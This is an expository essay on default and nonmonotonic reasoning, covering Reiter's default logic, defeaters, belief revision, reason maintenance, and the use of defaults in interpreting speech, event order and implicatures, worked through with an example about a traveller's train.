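# Default reasoning in conversational systems: drawing likely conclusions and taking them back

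## What is a default conclusion, and how is it drawn and taken back?

Default reasoning is reasoning from what normally happens. Someone who knows that a shop opens at nine expects to find it open at ten, without first ruling out problems such as a burst pipe, and drops that expectation on seeing a sign saying it is closed. Philosophers call such conclusions defeasible, meaning that present information justifies them but further information can overturn them. Aristotle distinguished generalizations that hold only "for the most part" from the exceptionless ones that deductive science requires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. The word "defeasible" came into philosophy from law in the late 1940s, when H. L. A. Hart pointed out that an agreement can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of exceptional circumstances. Exact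 theories came only around 1980, when artificial intelligence researchers wanted programs that could act on incomplete information.

Ana has a meeting at 4:00 in another town and asks an assistant, which might be a clerk or software, whether the 2:05 train will get her there in time. The train is scheduled to arrive at 3:10 and the walk from the station takes fifteen minutes, so the assistant says yes. Its information doesn't guarantee that answer, since signals fail and drivers fall ill. The assistant has applied a default rule, which allows a conclusion in normal cases as long as nothing known contradicts it. The default conclusion here is that the 2:05 will arrive on time. If the operator then announces a fifty-minute delay, the assistant should take back both that conclusion and its answer about the meeting.

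Deduction works differently. Suppose that every train on the line stops at Ana's station and that the 2:05 runs on the line. It follows that the 2:05 stops there, and this still follows whatever facts are added to those two premises. Logicians call this property monotonicity. A conclusion that follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that includes them. In nonmonotonic reasoning, adding information can remove conclusions as well as add them.

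The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, distinguishes deductive from defeasible arguments by whether a person can rationally give up the conclusion and keep every premise. This is impossible with a deductive argument. But suppose a traveler has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. When he meets a black one in Australia, he must drop the conclusion, though every swan he saw earlier was still white. Likewise, Ana can learn that her train is late and still believe that the timetable lists it and that listed trains normally run on time.

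Deduction can't handle exceptions simply by writing them into the rule, as in "if a train is scheduled, and there is no strike, and no signal has failed, then it arrives on time." *A tutorial on default reasoning* (Antoniou, 1998) explains why, using the example of a commuter who usually takes the bus. The list of possible obstacles has no natural end. More seriously, a reasoner can apply a deductive rule only after establishing every one of its conditions. The commuter would have to call the news agencies each morning about strikes and icy streets before choosing how to travel, and wouldn't get to work until the afternoon. He needs a rule he can apply when he has no information about an obstacle.

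### Reiter's default rule

The logician Raymond Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, supplied such a rule. It has a prerequisite, one or more justifications, and a conclusion, and on one line it looks like this:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

The reasoner has to believe the prerequisite already. The justification carries a much lighter burden: it only has to be consistent with what the reasoner believes. There may be no evidence for it at all, provided there is no proof against it. When both conditions hold, the reasoner may add the conclusion. For Ana's train the rule, which can go by the name of the punctuality rule, is

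scheduled(x) : on-time(x) / on-time(x)

or in words, "if x is a scheduled train, and it is consistent to assume that x will be on time, conclude that x will be on time." Reiter called a rule normal when, as here, its justification and its conclusion are the same statement.

Only some sentences with "most" justify a default rule. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, contrast "most birds fly" with "most voters prefer Carter." People told that Polly is a bird are ready to assume that Polly flies, but people told that Maureen is a voter don't assume that she prefers Carter, even if most voters do. Reiter and Criscuolo's test is to replace "most" with "typically." "Typically birds fly" sounds right, but "typically voters prefer Carter" does not. The rule about scheduled trains passes this test, at least for a reliable railway.

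A default theory combines a set of facts with a set of default rules. Reiter represents what someone who holds both should believe as an extension, a complete and coherent set of beliefs that the facts and rules allow. The definition is deliberately circular because a justification must be consistent with everything the reasoner ends up believing, including whatever the default rules contribute, which isn't known until they have been applied. Reiter therefore starts with a guessed set of beliefs, E, and constructs the smallest set that contains the facts, everything that follows deductively from its own members, and the conclusion of every default rule whose prerequisite is in the set under construction and whose justification is consistent with E. If the constructed set equals E, then E is an extension.

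Antoniou gives an equivalent procedure that a person can carry out by hand, using two lists. In holds the current beliefs and everything that follows deductively from them. Out holds the statements that must never become beliefs, because a rule already applied has assumed their opposites. The person applies rules one at a time until no more are applicable. If In and Out then share no statements, In is an extension. Otherwise, that order of applying the rules has failed.

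In Ana's case, the facts are that the 2:05 is a scheduled train and that, if it is on time, she makes the meeting. In starts with these facts and their consequences, and Out starts empty. The punctuality rule is applicable because "the 2:05 is scheduled" is in In and "the 2:05 is not on time" is not. Applying the rule adds "the 2:05 is on time" to In and "the 2:05 is not on time" to Out. "Ana makes the meeting" then follows by ordinary deduction and also goes into In. No rule remains to apply and the lists do not overlap, so In is an extension, and the only one.

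Suppose the operator now announces the fifty-minute delay. This adds "The 2:05 is not on time" to the facts, so it is in In from the start, and the punctuality rule never becomes applicable. The single extension of the enlarged theory contains neither "on time" nor "Ana makes the meeting." The new fact has removed both conclusions without any change to the rule, which still applies to every other train that day.

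Some theories have no extension. A rule with no prerequisite can cause this if it allows the conclusion that the train is late whenever it is consistent to assume that the train is on time. Applying the rule contradicts the assumption that made it applicable, but an extension can't leave an applicable rule unapplied. Antoniou reports two views of such cases. One is that a nonsensical rule deserves no answer, just as a buggy program doesn't. The other is that the lack of an extension is a fault, particularly in a system that gathers information from many sources, where one bad piece can spoil the rest. Reiter proved that a theory with only normal rules always has at least one extension, which matters once rules interact.

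Reiter's default logic is one of several nonmonotonic logics. Others are circumscription, autoepistemic logic and the framework of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer, 2026) presents a faster solver for that framework. Default logic is still used, lately to reason about obligations that have exceptions.

### When two rules disagree

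Suppose the assistant also knows that trains on lines under repair are normally late. Call this the repair rule:

scheduled(x) and repair(x) : not on-time(x) / not on-time(x)

Engineers are working on Ana's line, so both rules now have their prerequisites among the facts, and the outcome depends on which rule we apply first. If we start with the punctuality rule, "on time" enters In. We can then no longer assume "not on time", so the repair rule is blocked, and the result is an extension in which Ana makes her meeting. If we start with the repair rule, "not on time" enters In and blocks the punctuality rule, which gives a second extension. Each extension is internally coherent, but they contradict each other on the one point Ana asked about.

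Almost anyone who knew both rules would say that the train will probably be late. Reiter and Criscuolo found the same pattern in an example where Canadians are typically native English speakers, Quebecois typically are not, and all Quebecois are Canadians. These rules alone produce one extension in which a given Quebecois is a native English speaker and another in which they are not. Since default logic treats every extension as an acceptable set of beliefs, Reiter and Criscuolo concluded that the first must be ruled out.

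One way to remove it is to give priority to the more specific rule. Here that is the repair rule, which covers only the scheduled trains on lines under repair. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, formally defined this preference, under which general knowledge is used only where no more specific knowledge also applies. The preference makes sense because whoever wrote the repair rule already knew that these trains were in the timetable and still judged them likely to be late. The fact that the 2:05 is in the timetable therefore adds nothing that the rule's author hadn't already considered.

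Reiter and Criscuolo took another route and rewrote the general rule so that its justification names the exception:

scheduled(x) : on-time(x) and not repair(x) / on-time(x)

When the line is under repair, the new justification is inconsistent with the facts, so the amended punctuality rule cannot apply. The repair rule can, and the only extension has the train running late. On an ordinary day, with no information about repairs, the justification is consistent and the amended rule still gives "on time." The assistant does not have to check for engineering works first, as it would if "not repair" were in the prerequisite. It relies on the justification without adopting it as a belief, so the extension contains "the 2:05 is on time" but nothing about repairs.

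The amendment has drawbacks, which its inventors regretted. Rules with extra conditions in the justification are no longer normal, so they no longer guarantee an extension. They also lose semi-monotonicity, the property that adding another default rule never forces the reasoner to abandon an extension already reached. Someone must also foresee each exception and write it in, which is part of the problem with deductive rules, although the reasoner still doesn't have to check the exceptions one by one. A general preference for specific rules avoids that work, but it too has critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pollock rejected specificity as a general principle and accepted it only for a class of inferences from statistics, where knowing that most A's are B's, but that most A's that are also C's are not B's, does favor the figure for the narrower group.

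Specificity settles a conflict only when one class lies inside the other. Suppose the 2:05 is an express, and expresses normally arrive on time because signalers hold other traffic for them. The class of expresses and the class of trains on lines under repair overlap, but neither contains the other, so two extensions remain and no ordering by specificity will remove either. The standard example, again from Reiter and Criscuolo, is a man who is both a Quaker and a Republican, where Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not.

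A cautious, or "skeptical", reasoner accepts only what belongs to every extension. If Ana reasons this way, she draws no conclusion about punctuality, but she keeps default conclusions that the conflict doesn't affect, such as that a scheduled train will run. A bold, or "credulous", reasoner commits to one extension, or treats as acceptable any statement that belongs to at least one. Reiter and Criscuolo favor caution in the case of the Quaker Republican and would assume nothing about his views on war. Pollock also favors caution in his example of two equally reliable witnesses. If Jones walks into a windowless room and reports rain, and Smith then comes in and denies it, Pollock holds that the people in the room should form no belief about the weather.

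Boldness can be appropriate when the rules concern what to do. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, adopt it for conflicting norms, reasoning that caution would discard too many obligations that an agent might legitimately act on. Antoniou makes a related point about assumptions with the example of a traveler who has no forecast. She packs a sweater because the weather may be bad and a swimsuit because it may be good. The two assumptions contradict each other, but it is sensible to pack both items. Ana's question is factual, though, and a bold assistant could justify "yes" as well as "no". For that kind of question caution seems better, so long as the assistant tells her which two considerations conflict.

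### How a conclusion is lost

The announcement of a delay is the simplest kind of reason to take back the conclusion, since it is a reason to believe the opposite. Pollock calls this a rebutting defeater. It need not be certain. If a fellow passenger tells Ana that the 2:05 is running late, the passenger may be mistaken, but the remark still gives her a defeasible reason to think it is not on time.

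An undercutting defeater is evidence that a reason no longer supports its conclusion, but not evidence that the conclusion is false. Suppose Ana discovers that the timetable page she read dates from last winter. The page does list a 2:05 arriving at 3:10, but that is no longer much of a sign that the train will arrive then. Nothing she has learned suggests that it will be late, since the winter and summer timetables may agree about the 2:05. In Pollock's own example, an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend called Simon warns that Herbert is incompetent. Simon neither denies that Herbert made the report nor claims that all swans are white. Herbert could be incompetent and right by accident, but his report is no longer a reason to believe that not all swans are white.

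Rebuttal is mutual, while undercutting works in only one direction. A reason to believe "late" and a reason to believe "on time" rebut each other, so the reasoner must weigh them or withhold judgment. The date on the timetable undercuts the inference from the timetable, but nothing in the timetable counts against the date.

Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the passenger who reported the delay was reading the previous day's departures, that undercuts the report, and Ana's original conclusion stands again. Pollock calls this reinstatement. A reasoner that deletes a conclusion at the first objection and keeps no record of the argument for it cannot reinstate it later.

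Reiter's notation can express an undercutter, and the amended punctuality rule already contains one. If we delete the repair rule and keep the amended rule, news of engineering works blocks the inference to "on time" without supporting "late", so the assistant draws no conclusion either way. Reiter and Criscuolo wanted the same result for another of their examples. High school dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed, but from these two rules one should not conclude that a dropout has a job or that he lacks one. The semantic inheritance networks of the same period, which stored general knowledge as links between categories, could represent rebuttal but not undercutting.

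A reasoner may also drop a conclusion because someone takes back a reason for it. Ana's colleague Ben texts her from the station that the live board shows the 2:05 on time. A minute later he tells her to ignore that, because he is no longer sure which train he was looking at. He no longer vouches for his report, but he doesn't claim it was false. This is support withdrawal, which means taking back a reason without asserting that either the reason or the conclusion is false. It resembles undercutting, and the distinction depends on where the argument starts. Ben's second message is an undercutter if the argument infers the state of the board from his testimony, but it removes a premise if the argument starts from the state of the board.

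Each kind of loss affects a different part of Reiter's rule. A rebuttal supplies the opposite of the conclusion, an undercutter makes a justification inconsistent with what the reasoner knows, and a withdrawal removes the prerequisite. Only withdrawal removes facts, so it can undo deductive conclusions as well as default ones, since a deductive conclusion may no longer follow once one of its premises is gone.

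### Revision, contraction and the record of reasons

After the operator's announcement, Ana believes that the train will be late. After Ben's second message, if Ben was her only source, she merely stops believing that it will be on time. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) gave the standard theory of these two kinds of change, called AGM after their initials, in *On the logic of theory change*. It represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, K, that contains all its own logical consequences. Revision adds a sentence to K and removes whatever it must to keep the set consistent. Contraction removes a sentence and adds nothing. A third operation, expansion, adds a sentence and removes nothing, even if the result is inconsistent.

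A formula known as the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two:

K revised by p = (K contracted by not-p) expanded by p

To accept "the 2:05 is late," Ana first stops believing that it is not late, so she briefly has no view, and then adds the belief that it is late. Ben's withdrawal would leave her with no view permanently.

Removing a belief, which is called contraction, can require giving up other beliefs too. Ana believes that the train will be on time and that if it is on time she will make the meeting, so she concludes that she will make the meeting. To give up that conclusion, she has to give up the belief about the train or the conditional about the timing, because together they imply it. Logic alone doesn't determine which. The theory requires only that she lose as little as possible, and there are usually several ways to do that. Partial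 meet contraction, developed by Alchourrón and colleagues, takes all the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence, selects the best of them, and keeps what those have in common. To judge which are best, Gärdenfors proposed epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how much they are worth in inquiry. Ana would keep the conditional, because it rests on a map and some arithmetic, while the belief about the train rests on how the railway usually runs.

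Even the demand for minimal loss can lead to unjustified beliefs. Under one AGM postulate, recovery, contracting by a sentence and then adding it back restores every original belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had any child. A reliable source later reports that Cleopatra did have a child. The reader should now believe that she had a child, but recovery would also require him to believe in the son and the daughter again, although both beliefs came from the novel.

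AGM has no place for that kind of information, which matters particularly for default conclusions. Another of its postulates requires that, when new information is consistent with K, revision adds it and removes nothing. Suppose that on an ordinary day Ana's assistant, using the amended punctuality rule, believes "the 2:05 is on time" and has no opinion about repairs. It then learns that the line is under repair. This contradicts none of its beliefs, so the postulate requires it to keep "on time". But the news is an undercutter, so the assistant should drop that conclusion. Pollock and others concluded that belief change should rest on a theory of defeasible reasoning, rather than the reverse. On this approach, the system adds the new item to its basic information and then works out afresh what the default rules support.

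Jon Doyle had by then built a program that kept the necessary records. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes it in simplified form, using the name "reason maintenance," which Doyle came to prefer to the original "truth maintenance." The program stores statements as nodes, each of which is either in (believed) or out (not believed). It also stores reasons, each made up of a list of nodes that must be in, a list of nodes that must be out, and the node that the reason supports. A node is in exactly when at least one valid reason supports it through a chain that does not loop back on itself.

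A few such entries describe Ana's afternoon. "The timetable lists the 2:05" and "the live board shows the 2:05 on time," which comes from Ben's first message, are both in as premises. The node "the 2:05 will be on time" has two reasons. One requires the timetable node to be in and "the line is under repair" to be out. The other requires only the board node to be in. A further reason leads from "the 2:05 will be on time" to "Ana makes the meeting."

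Ben takes back his message. The program deletes the premise he supplied, so the board node goes out and the reason that depended on it is no longer valid. Before changing the conclusion, the program looks for another valid reason and finds the timetable. "On time" and "Ana makes the meeting" therefore stay in, and the correct answer to her question has not changed. Half an hour later, the operator confirms engineering works. "The line is under repair" comes in, which makes the timetable reason invalid. "On time" now has no valid reason, so it goes out, and so does "Ana makes the meeting". If Ben had not taken back his message, both would have stayed in, because a live reading of the board does not depend on the line being in normal order.

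Under Doyle's principle, a system keeps a belief that has lost one justification as long as an independent one remains, and abandons it when the last one is lost. Similarly, in Pollock's theory, a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it. A system can therefore err by dropping the conclusion "on time" as soon as Ben retracts, or by keeping it after the timetable reason has failed too. Researchers have since tested language models for both errors.

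The reasons in that principle must be independent. If Ben had only copied the timetable into his message, the record would show that his report depends on the timetable node, and withdrawing that node would remove both reasons. The reasons also must not form a loop. If the assistant enters "Ana attends, 4:00" in a shared calendar because it expects the train to be on time, it must not later use the calendar as evidence that the train will be on time.

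Saving a default conclusion as a plain fact can also do subtler damage. Antoniou reproduces an example from the logician David Makinson, a theory with no facts and two rules. One rule concludes *a* if *a* is consistent. The other concludes not-*a* from "*a* or *b*" if not-*a* is consistent. The theory has a single extension, which contains *a* and therefore also "*a* or *b*". If "*a* or *b*" is then saved as a fact, the rule for not-*a* can start from it, and a second extension appears in which *a* is false, even though "*a* or *b*" was already a conclusion. Unlike a proven lemma in mathematics, which can be used without its proof, a default conclusion separated from its reasons can support something those reasons would have ruled out.

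Gärdenfors and the philosopher Gilbert Harman objected to storing the reasons for beliefs, because people rarely remember why they believe what they believe. Gärdenfors added that keeping these records takes too much computation and that an entrenchment ordering can sometimes be used instead. Doyle replied that any ordering rich enough to recover the reasons takes at least as much work to update as the reasons themselves, and that his program was also designed to change as few beliefs as possible. The psychological objection is serious for a theory of human memory, but weaker for an assistant that can consult the timetable, Ben's message and Ben's retraction in the text of the conversation.

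### Would probabilities do the job instead?

Many people have seen this machinery as a roundabout way of handling likelihood. In their view, the assistant doesn't need default rules, only the probability that the 2:05 arrives on time given everything it knows. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 percent of scheduled trains are on time, but only 30 percent of those on lines under repair. When the assistant learns of the repairs, it lowers its probability from 95 to 30 percent. It faces no conflict of rules and no second extension. It also needs no separate principle of specificity, because conditioning on all the available information already means using the figure for the narrower class. Nonmonotonicity, on this view, is just the fact that the probability can fall as well as rise as information comes in.

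A puzzle called the lottery paradox makes this strong case stronger. Suppose the operator announces that it will cancel exactly one of the day's two hundred trains but doesn't say which. By default, each train runs. Reiter's logic yields two hundred extensions, each with a different train canceled. A cautious reasoner accepts only what all the extensions share, so it can't tell Ana whether the 2:05 will run, even though the chance that it will is 99.5 percent. Pollock's theory doesn't settle the question either, because the arguments for all the other trains together defeat the argument for each one. He adds that one may still conclude that the cancellation of any particular train is highly unlikely, but this falls back on probability just where it is most useful. Neufeld and Horton (2013), in *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge*, found a related problem with reasoning by cases: someone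 who knows only that one of two things is true may be entitled to a different default conclusion from the one that either alone would support. They showed that Reiter's original system can represent this difference, while some of its rivals cannot.

But Ana asked whether the train would get her to the meeting, not how probable that was, and she has to walk to the station or stay where she is. At some point she or the assistant must move from a probability to a plain statement that she can act on, combine with other plain statements, and take back if it proves wrong. A rule of asserting whatever is more than 99 percent probable fails for the two hundred trains. Each statement "this train will run" passes the threshold, but together they contradict the operator's announcement. So even someone who has all the probabilities still needs a theory of plain conclusions, with rules for how they combine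 and when they lapse.

In an earlier paper, *On Universal Theories of Defaults*, Doyle (1988) argues against the threshold on different grounds. He holds that the worth of an assumption depends on the consequences of holding it, and that probability is only one factor. Logical truths have the highest possible probability, but hardly any are worth thinking about. A visitor to an army base who can't read the insignia does well to address a soldier as a colonel when asking for directions. The assumption is probably false, since there are far more privates than colonels, but the soldier will correct it and will be flattered into helping. Doyle is equally critical of the opposite mistake, assuming whatever it would be useful to have true, which he identifies as wishful thinking.

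Doyle's main example is a driver who packs his car each morning without first inspecting the engine. Let *p* be the probability that the car works, *c* the small effort of packing it and turning the key, and *C* the large effort of a full inspection. If he assumes that the car works, he spends *c* when he is right and *c* plus *C* when he is wrong. If he doubts it, he spends *C* either way. Assuming therefore takes less effort on average whenever *p* times *C* is greater than *c*. If an inspection takes forty minutes and packing and starting the car takes two, he does better to assume the car works at any probability above 5 percent, far below the point at which anyone would call the belief likely. Doyle holds that most everyday defaults reflect a similar judgment that guessing takes little effort, errors are easy to correct, and the truth will come out soon anyway.

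The dispute is therefore fairly small, because probabilities and default rules have different uses. Probabilities help to decide which default rules are worth having and which of two conflicting rules to trust, and an assistant should use them where good figures exist. Default rules govern what happens once somebody has committed to an answer. Pollock's own system joins the two with a defeasible inference from "the probability of an A being a B is high" to "this A is a B," which can be defeated like any other. Doyle's arithmetic also shows how much depends on the consequences of a mistake. His table has no entry for a missed appointment, but Ana's would need one. An assistant can therefore be right to conclude that her train will be on time and still have reason to warn her that it might not be.

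## How do listeners use defaults to work out what a speaker means?

Suppose the assistant answers Ana, "Yes. You get in at 3:10. You walk to the office. Some of the seats are still free." Ana assumes that the assistant believes what it tells her, so she believes it too. She assumes that the walk comes after the arrival, although the grammar doesn't fix the order. She also assumes that some seats are gone, although the assistant mentioned only the free ones. Ana would drop any of these default conclusions if she learned, for example, that the assistant was guessing or that the train was empty.

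### From what someone says to what a listener believes

Speech acts are things people do by speaking, such as asserting, asking and warning. A program that plans or interprets them needs to describe how an assertion affects the beliefs of the people involved, and the effect varies a good deal. Appelt and Konolige (1988), in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts*, consider a hearer who already believes the opposite of what he hears. He may stay unconvinced even though he thinks the speaker is sincere, he may change his mind, or he may suspend judgment. A hearer with no prior opinion may still learn nothing if he thinks the speaker is incompetent or insincere.

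Early theorists looked for one effect common to every assertion, such as the hearer coming to believe that the speaker wants him to believe what is asserted. Appelt and Konolige argue that no such effect exists, because for any proposed effect someone can construct an assertion that lacks it. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque instead used a monotonic logic and attached conditions to each effect. But some of their conditions concern what a person does not believe, so a program would need an explicit record of everything each person doesn't know. Antoniou's commuter would face much the same problem if he had to rule out every strike and icy street before choosing a bus.

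Raymond Perrault (1990), in *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory*, used Reiter's default rules to describe the normal effect and let the context override it. (Appelt and Konolige were replying to an earlier version.) Two of his rules are defaults, and in the notation of the punctuality rule they look like this:

x says P : x believes P / x believes P

x believes that y believes P : x believes P / x believes P

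Perrault's first default rule is that an assertion normally shows what the speaker believes. The second, which he called belief transfer, is that people normally adopt the beliefs they attribute to others. He added strict rules, which allow no exceptions. Anyone who observes an utterance believes that it took place, and people remember what they believed a moment ago and continue to believe it. He also assumed that people apply the default rules when they reason about one another.

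Suppose Ben texts Ana from the station that the 2:05 train is late. She sees the message, so she believes that he sent it. She concludes by the first default that Ben believes the train is late, and by the second she believes it herself, since nothing she knows contradicts it. If Ben is lying and Ana doesn't suspect it, she ends up with the same beliefs. The theory correctly predicts that Ben won't come to believe his own lie, because his old belief that the train is on time persists and prevents him from adopting the new one.

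Perrault's rules give the wrong answer when a speaker bluffs. Suppose Ben has no idea whether the train is late but tells Ana that it is. Appelt and Konolige showed that Ben then convinces himself under these rules. He can work out that Ana now believes the train is late, and belief transfer lets him adopt her belief because he has no contrary belief. He remembers having no view a moment ago, but that is consistent with holding one now. This reasoning is circular because Ana's only reason for the belief is Ben's message, just as it is circular for an assistant to cite its own calendar entry as evidence about the train.

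The obvious repairs fail. A rule that ignorance persists would stop Ben from convincing himself, but also stop Ana from learning anything from him or anyone else. Adding conditions to the justifications would make the rules no longer normal, so Reiter's guarantee that an extension exists would be lost. Under strict persistence, a hearer who starts out believing the opposite can also never change her mind. The belief transfer rule is also hard to run on a computer. A program that works backward from a goal applies the rule to its own result, and one that works forward has to consider everything that one person believes about another's beliefs, most of which is irrelevant.

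Appelt and Konolige's alternative was hierarchic autoepistemic logic. An autoepistemic logic describes someone who reasons about their own beliefs, so a rule can depend on the absence of a belief. The hierarchic version sorts information into levels, with the strongest at the bottom. Each level inherits the conclusions of the levels below it, and its rules can depend on whether those levels lack some piece of information. For example, "penguins don't fly" goes a level below "birds fly," so the lower rule applies first and its conclusion blocks the upper one. Such a theory has a single smallest set of conclusions instead of Reiter's several extensions.

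For speech acts, the bottom level holds the strongest evidence about what the speaker and the hearer think, and the level above it holds two default rules. After saying P, the speaker believes P unless the bottom level shows that he doesn't. The hearer also believes P unless the bottom level shows that she doesn't, that she thinks the speaker doesn't, or that she thinks he wasn't trying to convince her. The last condition applies, for example, when she thinks he said "the train is late" only to test a microphone. It is an undercutter because it removes her reason to believe that the train is late without giving her evidence that it is on time.

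In the bluffing case, Ben's ignorance goes into the bottom level and blocks the speaker's rule, so he still has no view. Ana's ignorance doesn't go into that level, so she believes him. If she already thought the train was on time, a firm belief goes into the bottom level and blocks the hearer's rule, while a weak one goes above the speech-act rules, where Ben's message can override it. Further levels repeat the pattern for what Ben thinks Ana believes, what Ana thinks he thinks, and so on. The two researchers used the theory in GENESYS, a program that planned utterances. Someone still has to choose how firmly Ana should hold a belief, because they offered their logic as a framework that could accommodate many policies for changing one's mind.

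### Which event came first

Even a listener who believes every sentence of a story still has to work out how the events fit together. Lascarides and Oberlander (1993), in *Temporal Coherence and Defeasible Knowledge*, compare two short texts:

Max stood up. John greeted him.

Max fell. John pushed him.

The two texts have practically the same grammar, but readers assume that in the first the greeting came after the standing up, and that in the second the push came before the fall. Theories that derive the order of events from syntax and tense can explain the first text but not the second.

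Alex Lascarides and the philosopher Nicholas Asher explained the difference with default rules. Their work led to Segmented Discourse Representation Theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*. In this theory, two events in consecutive sentences are normally related by Narration, meaning that the first happened before the second. If the second sentence describes a state instead, the relation is normally Background. Other relations include Explanation, in which the second sentence gives the cause of what the first describes. Each default rule has the form "if A, then normally B," and strict axioms prevent incompatible relations from holding together.

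For the text about standing up, a reader needs only the Narration rule. Nothing most people know about greetings contradicts it, so the reader concludes that the greeting came second. For the text about falling, the reader has another default as well: if one sentence describes a person falling and the next describes someone pushing that person, the push normally caused the fall. Causes don't come after their effects, so this default puts the push first, which conflicts with the Narration rule. As with the repair rule for Ana's train, the more specific default takes precedence. Here that is the causal rule, because it covers only pushes and falls.

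Lascarides and Oberlander use another pair of examples to reject the seemingly simpler view that events come in the order of telling unless causal knowledge reverses them. In "Max took an aspirin. He was sick," the sickness came first and led him to take the aspirin. In "Max took an overdose of aspirin. He was sick," the overdose caused the sickness. Readers use causal knowledge in both cases, but it reverses the order only in the first. A theory therefore has to state which causal rules a reader has and how they interact with the rules about language, and not every defeasible logic produces the right interactions.

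Adding context can reverse the order again. Suppose a story reads: "John and Max are at the edge of a cliff. Max feels a sharp blow to the back of his neck. He falls. John pushes him. He rolls over the edge." Readers now prefer to put the fall before the push, even though "He falls. John pushes him" suggests the opposite order on its own.

Sometimes defaults conflict and neither overrides the other. Lascarides and Oberlander find "Max won the race. He was home with the cup" odd, but "Max won the race. He arrived home with the cup" acceptable. Describing a state right after an event suggests that the two overlap, and a person who is winning a race can't already be at home. The reader therefore can't relate the two sentences, somewhat like the cautious reasoner who can conclude nothing about the Quaker Republican. "Arrived" describes an event, so Narration applies without difficulty.

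Similar reasoning helps a listener decide whom a pronoun refers to. Lascarides and Oberlander take an example from the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs. In "John can open Bill's safe. He knows the combination," "he" refers to John. If the second sentence is "He must change the combination," "he" more naturally refers to Bill. Knowledge about combinations and opening safes is relevant to both cases, but other knowledge overrides it in the second.

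These examples are artificial, as Lascarides and Oberlander admit. Speakers rarely tell events in reverse without a signal such as "because" or "had pushed," and the psychologist Herbert Clark questioned whether isolated pairs of sentences reveal much about ordinary reading. Lascarides and Oberlander replied that one strength of their account is explaining how the reading changes as the context grows. Their theory also implies that a careful speaker has to plan around the listener's defaults. If John greeted Max first and Max then stood up, describing the events in the other order would mislead a listener who didn't already know the real order, even though both sentences are true.

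### "Some," and in fact all

When a listener infers from "some seats are free" that some seats are gone, the listener is inferring something the assistant left unsaid. The philosopher Paul Grice called such a meaning an implicature. This one is a scalar implicature because "some" and "all" belong to a scale on which "all" is the stronger word. Kissine and De Brabanter (2023), in *Pragmatic responses to under-informative some-statements are not scalar implicatures*, set out the reasoning that Grice's theory attributes to a listener. Suppose Ben texts Ana, "Some of the trains are late." Ana assumes that he is being as informative as the conversation requires and has evidence for what he says. "All of the trains are late" would have told her more, so it would have been odd for Ben to write "some" if he believed that all of them were late. Ben can see the departure board, so he knows whether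 all of them are late, and Ana concludes that not all of them are.

Ben can take back this conclusion without contradicting himself. He can write, "Some of the trains are late. In fact, all of them are." But "All of the trains are late. In fact, some of them are on time" is a contradiction, because the meaning of "all" rules out any of the trains being on time. Linguists call the first move cancellation and use it to test for implicatures. Ben could also have prevented the inference by writing "some, and possibly all."

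A listener also loses the implicature when one of the assumptions behind it fails. If Ana learns that Ben could see only half of the board, she can no longer assume that he knows about every train. She can then draw only the weaker conclusion that he doesn't believe all of them are late. The news about the board undercuts her original conclusion by removing support for it, whereas Ben rebuts that conclusion when he contradicts it by adding "in fact, all of them are".

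Some implicatures are harder to cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the linguist Kasia Jaszczolt, in which Fred asks whether Wilma's piano recital was a success and Wilma replies that lots of people left before the end. She only implies that it wasn't a success, but she would have trouble taking that back because it was the main thing she meant. Jaszczolt concludes that how easily a meaning can be cancelled depends on how salient it is, not on whether the speaker stated it.

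### Automatic, or worked out in context?

Linguists disagree about how a listener gets from "some" to "not all." Stephen Levinson holds that certain words and constructions carry such meanings by default, and he derives these defaults from three rules of thumb that speakers and listeners share. The first is "what isn't said, isn't," so a listener who hears "some" infers "not all." The second is that a simple expression has its stereotypical meaning, so a "tea cup" is a cup for drinking tea. The third is that an abnormal way of speaking signals an abnormal situation. On Levinson's account, the default arises as soon as the listener has processed the word, often before the sentence ends, and the context may then remove it.

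Jaszczolt also thinks listeners grasp some meanings automatically, but by drawing on the situation and shared knowledge as well as the words. For example, someone who hears that the baby cried and the mother picked it up assumes, without consciously working it out, that she is the baby's own mother. Dan Sperber, Deirdre Wilson and Robyn Carston reject a separate class of default meanings. In relevance theory, which Sperber and Wilson founded, listeners infer "not all" from "some" in context, when it helps to make the remark relevant, just as they infer anything else a speaker leaves unsaid.

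One argument against Levinson is that his account would make listeners waste effort. If they immediately took "five" to mean "exactly five," then on hearing "Five votes are needed to pass the proposal," they would have to cancel that meaning a moment later, because six votes would pass it too. A listener who waits for the whole sentence avoids this backtracking. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is hard to tell whether a listener drew an inference and then canceled it or never drew it at all.

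Response times can test the disagreement. If "not all" is an immediate default, people should reach it at least as quickly as the bare meaning of "some." Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, asked participants to judge sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals," which is true if "some" allows "all" and false if it means "some but not all." In the first experiment, the instructions told participants which meaning to use, and they took significantly longer and made more mistakes with "some but not all." Because answering "false" might be slower than answering "true," the researchers ran a second experiment in which the correct answer was the same under both meanings, and they found the same result. Huang and Snedeker (2018), reviewing this work in *Some inferences still take time*, report that when participants chose their own reading, those who answered "false"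 also took longer.

Ira Noveck found something similar when people infer "and then" from "and." Children heard descriptions that reversed the order of events and judged whether the descriptions were true. Those who accepted the reversed descriptions answered faster than those who rejected them, which suggests that inferring "then" takes time.

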